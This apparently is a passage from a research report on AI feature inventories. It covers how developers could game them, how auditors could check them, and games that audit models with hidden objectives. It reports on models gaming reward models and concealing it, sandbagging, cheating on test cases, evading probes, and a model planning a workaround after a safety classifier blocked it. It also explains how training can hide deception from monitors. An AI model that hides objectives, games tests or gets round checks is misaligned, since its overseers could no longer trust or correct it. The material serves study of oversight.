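Minder and colleagues largely solved both problems with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features across a batch of text and does not penalise length. Splitting a shared feature then uses up two of those places instead of one. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the apparently new features were artefacts with the old penalty, but most were genuine with BatchTopK. The new features included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own experiences and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

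The list was still incomplete. The researchers took the base model's activations, added everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the two models, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) took the simpler approach of subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. This method yielded many more features specific to the chat model than the crosscoder had. Subtraction makes sense only when the two models' activations are directly comparable, as they are for successive versions built on the same weights.

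Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models with different architectures by reserving some features for each model in advance. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it could make answers on sensitive topics either more or less like propaganda. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about.

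Most of the features the method classed as exclusive to one model did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the useful ones by filtering the labels for possible concerns and then steering the models. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the party-alignment feature appeared in all three, but the feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two. The method also had difficulty in early tests that compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Those tests are closer to a routine update than a comparison between two companies' models is.

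A list of changes would be much cheaper to label. If it had 5% as many entries as the full inventory, or 1.7 million, labelling them with Fable 5.2 would cost about $31,000, though reviewing them all by hand would still take 14 person-years. Collection and training would cost about $520,000 instead of $260,000, because a crosscoder of the same size needs activations from two models and has twice as many parameters. The total would be lower than for a new full inventory if the developer used an expensive labelling model, but higher if it used a cheap one. A dictionary of differences could be much smaller and might save money with either labelling model.

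For someone who already knows the previous version, a list of changes would probably be more useful than millions of mostly familiar entries, because it directs attention to what training has just altered. But the list would be of little use without a full inventory to start from. It could also miss an important kind of change, in which later layers start to use a feature differently while its direction and length stay the same. A crosscoder trained only on the feature's own layer would class that feature as shared.

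## How could a developer make its inventory look better than its model?

An inventory with only accurate entries could still make a model look safer than it is. The developer decides which version of the model to analyse, which dictionary to publish, how to word the labels and which entries to leave out, and readers at levels 1 and 2 see only the result of those choices. A developer could also train the model until the worrying features disappear, which might hide a concept from the dictionary without changing what the model does. There is no public evidence that any developer has gamed a feature inventory, but companies have done comparable things with benchmark scores and drug trials.

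### Honest mistakes and gaming

Many inventories will contain unintentional errors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that each was partly right. An error in an inventory is gaming, rather than an honest mistake, if it results from a choice the developer made to make the model look better.

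Outsiders can rarely observe a developer's motives, but honest mistakes should not nearly all favour the developer. Suppose a check finds 40 wrong labels on safety-related features. If the errors are random, about half should make a feature sound more alarming than it is. If 36 of the 40 make it sound milder, chance is a very poor explanation, because a fair coin gives 36 or more heads in 40 tosses only about once in ten million tries. The cause could still be innocent, since the model that wrote the labels may tend to produce mild wording. A developer that noticed this bias and kept it to look better would be gaming the inventory.

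### Choosing what to analyse

An honest developer may well analyse an early version of its model, because the analysis takes time and training continues meanwhile. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and believes the destructive behaviour it studied was much rarer and less severe in the final version, so the early snapshots probably made the model look worse. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again took all the activations in its section on internals from an early snapshot, although most of the card's other tests used the final one.

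Another developer could use the same freedom to pick a snapshot from before the stage of training that introduced a problem, and publish its inventory under the product's name. Labels and examples look much the same whichever version they come from, so a reader at level 1 or 2 could not discover the mismatch unless the developer disclosed it.

The choice of layer is just as hard to question. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained probes on the layers of a small Gemma model and chose layer 20, where the probes detected toxic responses best. A developer could make the same comparison for deception and build its dictionary on the layer where detection is worst. It would report something like "layer 12 of 60" in the inventory, which looks like a technical detail, and a reader would need activations from other layers to learn what the choice had left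 out.

The text sample affects which features the dictionary learns. Suppose the concept of covering up a failed task is active on one token in 1,000 when the model works as an agent, and never otherwise. If agent transcripts make up 20% of the sample, the concept appears once in 5,000 tokens, and the dictionary will very probably learn a feature for it. If they make up 0.001%, it appears once in 100 million tokens, and even a dictionary as large as Anthropic's biggest for Claude 3 Sonnet would probably have no feature for it. Level 1 readers see none of the sample. Level 2 readers see examples, but these come from the same sample, so the published entries look fine and don't show that a feature is missing.

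A developer could make its inventory look better by choosing either a small or a large dictionary. A small dictionary might have one broad feature for tricks and disguises where a larger one has separate features for lying to a user and evading a monitor. The broad entry would sound harmless, and its examples would fit its description. With a large dictionary of 34 million features, the developer could truthfully announce that only 0.001% of them concern deception, which would still be 340 features.

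### Publishing the best of several

Because a dictionary's features depend partly on the random seed, a developer could train several dictionaries and publish the one that looks best. Suppose that five worrying concepts each have an independent 60% chance of getting a feature in any one dictionary. A dictionary would show three of them on average, but if the developer trained ten, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one dictionary showed only one of the five or none. At the $240,000 estimated earlier for a frontier model, training all ten would cost $2.4 million. Readers would see one normal-looking inventory and couldn't tell that the other nine existed.

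Something similar has happened with Chatbot Arena, a public benchmark that ranks models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, so publishing only that one raises the company's score without any improvement in the model.

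The same trick works with older explanation methods. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, looked for simple sets of rules that imitated an unfair model's decisions. Among the many sets that imitated it well, some looked considerably fairer than the model. A company could present one of these as the explanation of its model, just as it could choose the most flattering of several dictionaries that fit the activations about equally well.

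A developer can also choose which interpretability tool's results to publish. In one session in the Mythos Preview card, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model accepted this, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while it wrote the plan, but the activation verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic published both readings and concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. A developer that published only the verbalizer's output would have given readers a much more reassuring account.

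### Wording labels and withholding entries

Suppose a feature fires when a company's representative gives a customer a false excuse. "Lying to customers" would be an accurate label. "Customer service explanations" is milder but would score almost as well on the usual label test. If one of the test's 50 random passages comes from an ordinary customer service conversation, the milder label still gets 99 out of 100 right. A level 1 reader who searches for "lying" will not find the feature. At level 2 the examples would expose the problem, but only to someone who opened that entry among millions.

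The developer could change many labels at once by telling the labelling model to prefer neutral language, an instruction that would look like a sensible style choice. This could also affect later safety tests. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. The team would miss any feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding description.

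Withholding entries is the hardest choice to criticise because there are good reasons for it. Barez and colleagues advise researchers not to publish detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm is too great. A developer could therefore withhold features related to biological weapons and give the same reason for withholding some that are merely embarrassing. An inventory based on a dictionary like Anthropic's largest could already leave out some 22 million features because they never fire, so readers would probably not notice another 500 missing entries. Even if the developer published the number of withheld entries, readers would not know whether they concerned pathogens or lying to users.

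The history of drug trials gives an idea of how much wording and withholding can achieve together. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and looked for them in medical journals:

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
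|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were reported as positive, compared with 51% of all the trials. Most of the distortion came from the 22 unpublished trials, but another 11 were published in articles that presented the results more favourably than the FDA had. Turner and colleagues could measure this only because the companies had to give the FDA the full set of trials. Readers of a level 2 inventory have no full set to compare it with.

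### Training the features away

Even a harmless model's inventory should include features for deception, but a journalist or regulator might treat the number of these features as a measure of danger. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to lower that number.

Suppose a model represents an intention to deceive with the activation (1, 0), and the dictionary's deception feature reads the first number. Training that penalises the feature could make the model more honest. But it could also move the representation to (0, 1) and adapt the later layers to use the second number. The feature would then stay at zero while the model deceived people as before.

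In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a classifier that looked fairer than it was. LIME and SHAP are tools that explain a model's decision by testing how its answer changes across many altered versions of the case. The classifier discriminated by race on real cases but detected the altered ones and applied a harmless rule to them, so the tools often attributed its decisions to that rule. Training against features could produce a similar result even if nobody intended it.

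Anthropic says that it "never used feature activations as a direct training signal" for Mythos Preview. But it sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed, which can have a weaker, indirect version of the same effect. If 1,000 training episodes contain bad behaviour and the features flag 600, removing those 600 leaves 400 that the features do not detect, so no remaining problems would be flagged. Fixing the cause is better than removing episodes, because it can also prevent cases that the features missed. For example, in the task where Mythos Preview emptied files, supplying the missing deletion tool would help whether or not a feature fired.

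Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on a model's internals. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* states the usual objection that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Opponents call the practice "the most forbidden technique", a name that Wehner and Fritz credit to Mowshowitz. They mainly argue that interpretability should serve as an independent test. A developer that trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations. If it has also trained on the activations, it may have no independent evidence left.

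*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, another LessWrong post, defends research on the practice. Its author, who has worked on such methods, points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and sees no reason in principle to accept such stand-ins when they are based on behaviour but forbid them when they are based on internals. Using internals might make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. The author also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the independent test.

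But the same post warns against a practice very close to gaming an inventory. If developers train a model against a fixed probe, they can probably find the concept again afterwards by training a new probe. But if they keep retraining the probe as the model trains, they pressure the model to become hard to probe at all. A developer would be doing much the same thing if it made a new dictionary after each round of training and resumed training whenever a deception feature reappeared.

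Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes a commercial case for training with interpretability tools. It concedes that simple versions fail, because a model penalised through a probe learns to evade the probe, and a model prevented from learning along one feature's direction eventually finds another way to express the concept. Goodfire instead runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model and uses the result to reward the model being trained. Since the copy never changes, the model being trained cannot raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this method reduced hallucinations and remained effective over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also uses features to reward factually correct claims.

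Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, but says this separation has limits if both sets depend on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. A developer that uses one sparse autoencoder in training therefore should not expect an inventory made with a second one to be a fully independent check.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Wehner and Fritz trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer responses that their probes rated as less toxic, and the share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14–15%. Probes held out of training still detected toxicity well, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99. When an ordinary text classifier rated the responses instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but the held-out probes had an AUC of only 0.87 and newly trained probes only 0.77. Training on behaviour alone may therefore also make a model's internals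 harder to read.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the training loss as a penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, and the toxicity rate was 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. They ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy. They could check whether the behaviour had really changed because toxicity is easy to recognise in a model's responses, but researchers often lack such a check for deception.

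Other studies that Wehner and Fritz review found more evasion. Gupta and Jenner reported that models can learn to evade simple probes during reinforcement learning, but two more robust designs resisted this. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that the training setup determined whether models became honest or evasive. The study's lie detector responded largely to whether a statement was true, but partly to superficial cues that a model could in principle learn to exploit.

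If the inventory for a developer's previous model listed twenty features for deception and the inventory for its new model lists none, the new model may be more honest, or it may represent deception in a way the dictionary misses. A reader could not tell which from the published inventory, but the second explanation is more likely, because even an honest model needs a concept of deception.

### What would limit gaming?

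At present, a developer that dislikes its inventory can keep it private. Developers would be more tempted to game their inventories if a law or pressure from customers made publication hard to avoid.

Even then, some moves would risk exposure. Training against features would involve many employees, any of whom could report it, and a written instruction to rename features about lying would badly damage the developer's reputation if it became public. The developer has much less to fear from choices it can plausibly justify on other grounds. An employee may not even realise that a colleague chose a layer or a text sample for its effect on the results.

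Fixed reporting rules handle such choices better because the developer no longer makes them. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete samples, reporting negative cases and comparing results with a meaningless baseline. Barez and colleagues want every report to state how much of the model it covers, so that a developer writes "we found no deception circuit in the parts we examined" rather than "there is no deception circuit".

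Medicine has tried fixed rules on a large scale. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of those published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit. Of those published later, only 2 of 25 did. Registration is a plausible cause, though other things changed over the same period. But journals don't always enforce such rules. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes seriously enough to need a correction. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters that the COMPare team sent.

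Independent researchers with access to a model's activations could also check its inventory against dictionaries of their own. The three safeguards would work against different moves:

| Move | Fear of exposure | Fixed reporting rules | Cross-checks by outsiders with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a flattering snapshot | Some deterrent, since staff know which version they released | Could require the released version | Would show that features behave differently in the released model |
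| Choosing a convenient layer, text sample or size | Weak, because there is usually a technical excuse | Could set all three in advance | Could examine other layers and texts |
| Publishing the best of several dictionaries | Some deterrent, since training leaves records | Could require a count of all runs and their results | New runs would reveal missing features |
| Giving features mild labels | Strong if the instruction is explicit, otherwise weak | Could require a standard labelling model and prompt | Could relabel the features |
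| Withholding embarrassing entries | Some deterrent | Could require the number withheld and the reasons | Would find them in the full dictionary |
| Training against features | Strong, because many people would know | Could require disclosure of any tools used in training | Might detect the concept with new probes, but could also fail |

Fixed rules can become outdated in a field that changes this quickly. If a rule specified the middle layer, for example, developers could have to keep publishing that layer's features after researchers had found a better place to look. Developers would also know exactly which layer to keep free of features that would look bad. The rules could instead let the developer choose some layers and have someone else pick another at random after training, so that the developer could not prepare for it.

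## What could a regulator or auditor verify?

At levels 1 and 2, an auditor can verify that a developer has published a list and that its entries are consistent with each other, but not that they describe a real model. To check the more important claims, an auditor needs level 4 access, which makes it possible to test the dictionary on new text and see whether a feature changes what the model does. An auditor cannot establish that an inventory is complete at any level of access. In experiments with deliberately flawed models, internal access has sometimes helped auditors find the flaw, but dictionary features have usually helped less than training data or well-chosen prompts.

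In *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than conversations with a model. Their scale of access runs from behavioural (asking questions and reading the answers), through documentation, to grey-box and white-box access, which include some or all of the model's internals. On this scale, an inventory at level 1 or 2 is documentation, and only level 4 lets an auditor examine the model itself. Seth and Sankarapu use the scale in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) to compare what laws require with what outsiders can check. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or put a bound on how biased its answers are. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so behavioural tests alone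 cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

### What an auditor can check at each level

| Claim | Level 1: labels | Level 2: examples and statistics | Level 3: dictionary weights | Level 4: running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The labels fit the examples | No | Yes, for the examples the developer chose | Same as level 2 | Yes, and on new text too |
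| The dictionary reconstructs activations | No | No | Only for activations the developer supplies | Yes |
| The dictionary belongs to the deployed model | No | No | No | Only with proof that the audited model is the deployed one |
| A feature affects behaviour | No | No | No | Yes, by adding or removing it |
| Nothing important is missing | No | No | No, but withheld entries become visible | No, but an auditor can find some omissions |

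At level 1, an auditor can count the entries and compare them with the developer's other statements. If a system card mentions a feature for guilt and shame and the list has no such label, one document is wrong or incomplete. The labels' wording also gives a rough idea of which entries would reappear in a new training run. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the labels of GPT-2 features, and it predicted which were stable with 88% accuracy. But a developer could write a plausible list of labels without training a dictionary.

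Level 2 lets an auditor have a different language model relabel the examples, which would expose many labels that are too mild. The auditor still can't confirm that a feature fires on the passages listed for it, but can check whether the published statistics are consistent. If each entry gives the share of tokens on which its feature fires, these shares must add up to the average number of features active on a token. If the developer reports an average of 300 but the shares add up to 240, either a figure is wrong or the list omits features that account for an average of 60 activations per token. The check works only for common features, because leaving out 500 features that each fire once in ten million tokens would change the sum by 0.00005.

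An auditor who has the dictionary's weights can count the withheld features exactly by subtracting the number of published entries from the number of columns in the matrix D. The published features closest to a withheld one suggest its subject. The developer probably has a good reason to withhold a feature that lies close to several about pathogens, but may not have one for withholding a feature that lies close to "false excuses to customers".

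Level 3 is not enough to check the reconstruction, because the auditor has only the activations the developer hands over, and these are easy to fake. The developer could add up the directions of a few features and present the sum as an activation from the model, and the dictionary would reconstruct it perfectly.

At level 4, the auditor can measure the error on text they choose. They can also measure a feature's sensitivity, as Lan and colleagues recommend. If sensitivity is low, the auditor can use a method described by Barez and colleagues to check whether a narrower feature has absorbed part of the concept. The auditor trains a probe for the concept, such as deception, and looks for passages where the probe responds strongly but the feature does not. If another feature active on those passages, perhaps one for phishing emails, points in much the same direction as the probe, absorption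 is the likely cause.

Showing that a feature affects behaviour takes several experiments. Barez and colleagues use the criteria of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a developer claims that a feature makes its model refuse requests for help with weapons. If the feature is necessary, removing it should stop the refusals. If it is sufficient, activating it on harmless requests should produce refusals. If it is specific, neither change should have much effect on anything else, such as refusals on other subjects. The auditor should also steer the model with random directions of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model. The developer's claim may still be true if a test fails. For example, refusals may continue without the feature because another mechanism in the model also produces them.

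### Is it the same model?

Even a thorough level 4 audit proves nothing about a product if the developer gave the auditor a different model. Cryptography and special hardware could in principle rule this out.

The simplest tool is a commitment. The developer puts the file of weights and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from it to the weights, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. An auditor who later receives the file and the random number can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. This is practical even for large models, since a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second can process a trillion one-byte weights in about 17 minutes.

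A developer can commit to its dictionary and labels in the same way, so that it cannot quietly correct the entries an auditor has chosen to test. But it could still commit to one model and serve another, because a commitment does not show which weights its servers are using.

Secure hardware could close this gap. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. It can sign a statement of exactly which program and files it has loaded. For an audit, the developer would load the committed weights and dictionary into an enclave. The auditor would submit text and receive the active features and reconstruction error without seeing the weights. If the servers that answer customers also ran in enclaves, their signed statements would show that they used the same weights.

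Seth and Sankarapu judge that enclaves can already handle probes and smaller experiments on models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that the overhead is prohibitive for models of 405 billion or more. That would exclude the largest open-weight models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and probably the leading closed ones.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer would prove mathematically that an output came from the committed weights, without revealing those weights, and anyone could check the proof. But a model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token, and proving them all takes far more computation than running the model. Such proofs are therefore better suited to occasional spot checks than to all of a commercial service's traffic. Seth and Sankarapu leave the use of these proofs in audits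 as an open question.

A cruder check, which needs no new technology, is to send the same prompts to the audited copy and the public service and compare how often each gives particular answers. This would reveal a very different model, but not a slightly older version or a substitute trained to behave alike. Once the auditor is confident of having the right model, checking whether the dictionary was made from it is much easier. A dictionary made from an early snapshot should reconstruct the released model's activations noticeably worse than the developer reported, unless training changed the model little in between.

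Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot audit that uses enclaves. The developer makes one precise claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It supports the claim with a probe that recognises such requests from the activations, an experiment that identifies which parts of the model the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that this mechanism emerged during safety training. The auditor repeats the work inside an enclave on a fixed computing budget, such as one GPU for a day, and publishes the outcome even if the replication fails. An independent body sets minimum standards beforehand, including an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe.

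None of this requires a feature dictionary, which is sensible for a known risk because probes usually detect known concepts better than features do. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train its model to pass, but they expect this to be harder when several kinds of evidence have to be consistent. Lan and colleagues warn that, with any standard procedure, passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

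### What a random sample can establish

An auditor can't test 34 million entries one by one but can draw some at random. As an illustration, suppose that 300 randomly drawn entries all pass. If a share p of all the entries were wrong, the probability of drawing 300 good ones would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the entries are wrong. In an inventory of 34 million, that is up to about 340,000 entries.

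Up to 340,000 entries could be wrong, and these could include every entry that matters for safety. To lower that limit to 340, an auditor would have to test about 300,000 entries without finding a failure.

Sampling from the safety-relevant entries makes more sense. If there are 5,000 of them and the auditor checks a random 300 and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 50 of the 5,000 are wrong. But the auditor first has to identify the safety-relevant entries, and searching the labels would miss every dangerous feature with a harmless-sounding label. With level 4 access, the auditor can instead run text about deception, weapons or sabotage through the model and collect the features that respond most, regardless of their labels.

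At level 2, even a perfect result would apply only to the passages that the developer chose to show.

### Estimating how much is missing

An auditor with level 4 access could try to estimate the total number of features with a second dictionary and a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

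As an illustration, suppose that a developer lists 1,000 safety-relevant features. The auditor's own dictionary finds 400, and 240 of these match entries on the developer's list. The list contains 60% of what the auditor found, so perhaps it contains 60% of everything there is to find. The estimated total is then

1,000 × 400 / 240 ≈ 1,667.

About 667 features would be missing from the developer's list. The auditor has found 160 of those, and the other 507 or so would be in neither dictionary.

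The formula is valid only if the two searches are independent and every feature is equally easy to find. Sparse autoencoders violate both conditions. They miss some of the same features. If the model had 1,000 more relevant concepts that were too rare for either dictionary to learn, the auditor's three numbers would not change, and the estimate would be 1,000 too low. Features that both dictionaries can learn also differ greatly in how easy they are to find. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries of the same model, the features that fired most often tended to appear in all nine, while those that fired least often tended to appear in only one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most GPT-2 features appear in either nearly every run or almost none.

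Unstable features cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If 100 of the auditor's 160 unmatched features represent concepts that the developer's list also covers, but in slightly different directions, the true overlap is 340 instead of 240, and the estimate should have been 1,176. The estimate also depends on the size of the dictionaries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, which would suggest a total of around 437,000. But the shared percentage shrinks as dictionaries grow, so doubling the size of both would more than double the estimate for the same model.

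Training more dictionaries may not produce a complete inventory. Paulo and Belrose counted the features that appeared in only one dictionary. The count fell as they added runs, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continued, each new dictionary would add features that no other had found.

Close agreement between two dictionaries can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. They suspect this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers. An auditor would therefore need to use a new seed, or the two dictionaries might agree for reasons unrelated to the model.

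Blind spots lower the estimate of 1,667 and unstable features raise it, so the auditor can't tell whether it is too high or too low. The 160 unmatched features are more useful than the total, because the auditor can read their examples, look for near equivalents on the developer's list and ask the developer to explain the rest.

### A model with a hidden objective

A more direct way to learn what audits miss is to give auditors a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe how it was trained. It first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward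 models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, but one was giving lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu count this as evidence for internal access, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But that comparison cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

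Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 13% of the time, and 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may overstate its ability.

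Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a dictionary trained on the flawed model's own training data, but failed when the dictionary's training text left out the documents about the invented study. The dictionary may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search the data. This is a serious problem for inventories, because a developer that doesn't know about a flaw has no reason to include the relevant documents in the dictionary's training text.

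Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a dictionary and a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences, both trained only on generic text. To win, the agent had to identify the root cause, not just list odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The dictionary contained features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. A reader who found the chocolate feature in a published inventory would have had no reason to worry about it.

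Access to the training data made the biggest difference. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did so well that the natural language autoencoder added nothing. They typically searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

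Training data was probably more useful in the game than it would be in a real audit, because the game's designers had planted documents that described the flaw. Anthropic points out that the data behind a real model's misbehaviour may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible. An auditor would then have to rely more on talking to the model and examining its internals.

### How far can auditors rely on verbal descriptions?

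Developers already use natural language autoencoders in their own audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used one to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer had mentioned grading.

An outside auditor could use the same tool to check a developer's claim that its model rarely suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure by changing things that should affect those beliefs. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to seem more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Among 50 real coding sessions,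 the method flagged two, both of which were about designing tests. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a score of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

These descriptions also contain invented details, and they depend on the choice of layer. In the hidden-objective game, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe. Describing every token's activation in a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take 5 million tokens, which would cost $200 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2's output. Dictionary features take little enough compute to run on every token, which is an advantage for an auditor who has to search thousands of transcripts.

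An auditor may also receive a modified model that has no natural language autoencoder of its own. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the original model's autoencoder would still work on twelve modified models, each of which hinted at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) but never said it. The autoencoder named the word at 14–27% of the positions examined, so auditors may not need a new one for every version. However, the models' hints could have revealed the word, so this was easier than detecting an objective that leaves no trace in the text.

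### AuditBench

The hidden-objective game involves only one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

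The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The table gives the results for some of the tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Uses the model's internals |
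|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | No |
| Continuing raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% | No |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% | No |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with many varied prompts | 51.6% | No |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% | No |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Yes |

Plain conversation was enough for more than a third of the investigations. The best tools used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts and needed no access to activations. They require more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer or submit text without the usual chat format. A regulator could ask a developer for this access without obtaining any information about the model's internals.

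Dictionary features gave little benefit on any type of model. To prepare them for the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general questions through the target model, listed the 50 strongest features at each token and discarded the positions where the features had no common theme. The features came from Goodfire's dictionary for the original Llama, so they may have represented the implanted behaviours poorly. An auditor with an inventory for an older version of a model would have the same problem.

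Features did make a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features. The features pointed it towards AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 15 of 16 runs with either of two prompting tools and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations in words.

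In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the features. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers only for the test cases. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have followed the clue, so these results reflect the agent's ability as much as the dictionary's quality.

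Other internal tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty hurt the audits because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

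AuditBench may also understate the value of internal access, because most of its hidden behaviours eventually show up in conversation. Its models had learned not to confess to these behaviours, but they hadn't learned to suppress them during tests. Internal evidence should matter more for models that do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of auditors had to work out which of ten models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Black-box access was not enough, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Dictionary features and probes showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging, so the result is not strong evidence that features would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer.

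## What would publication reveal to competitors, litigants and attackers?

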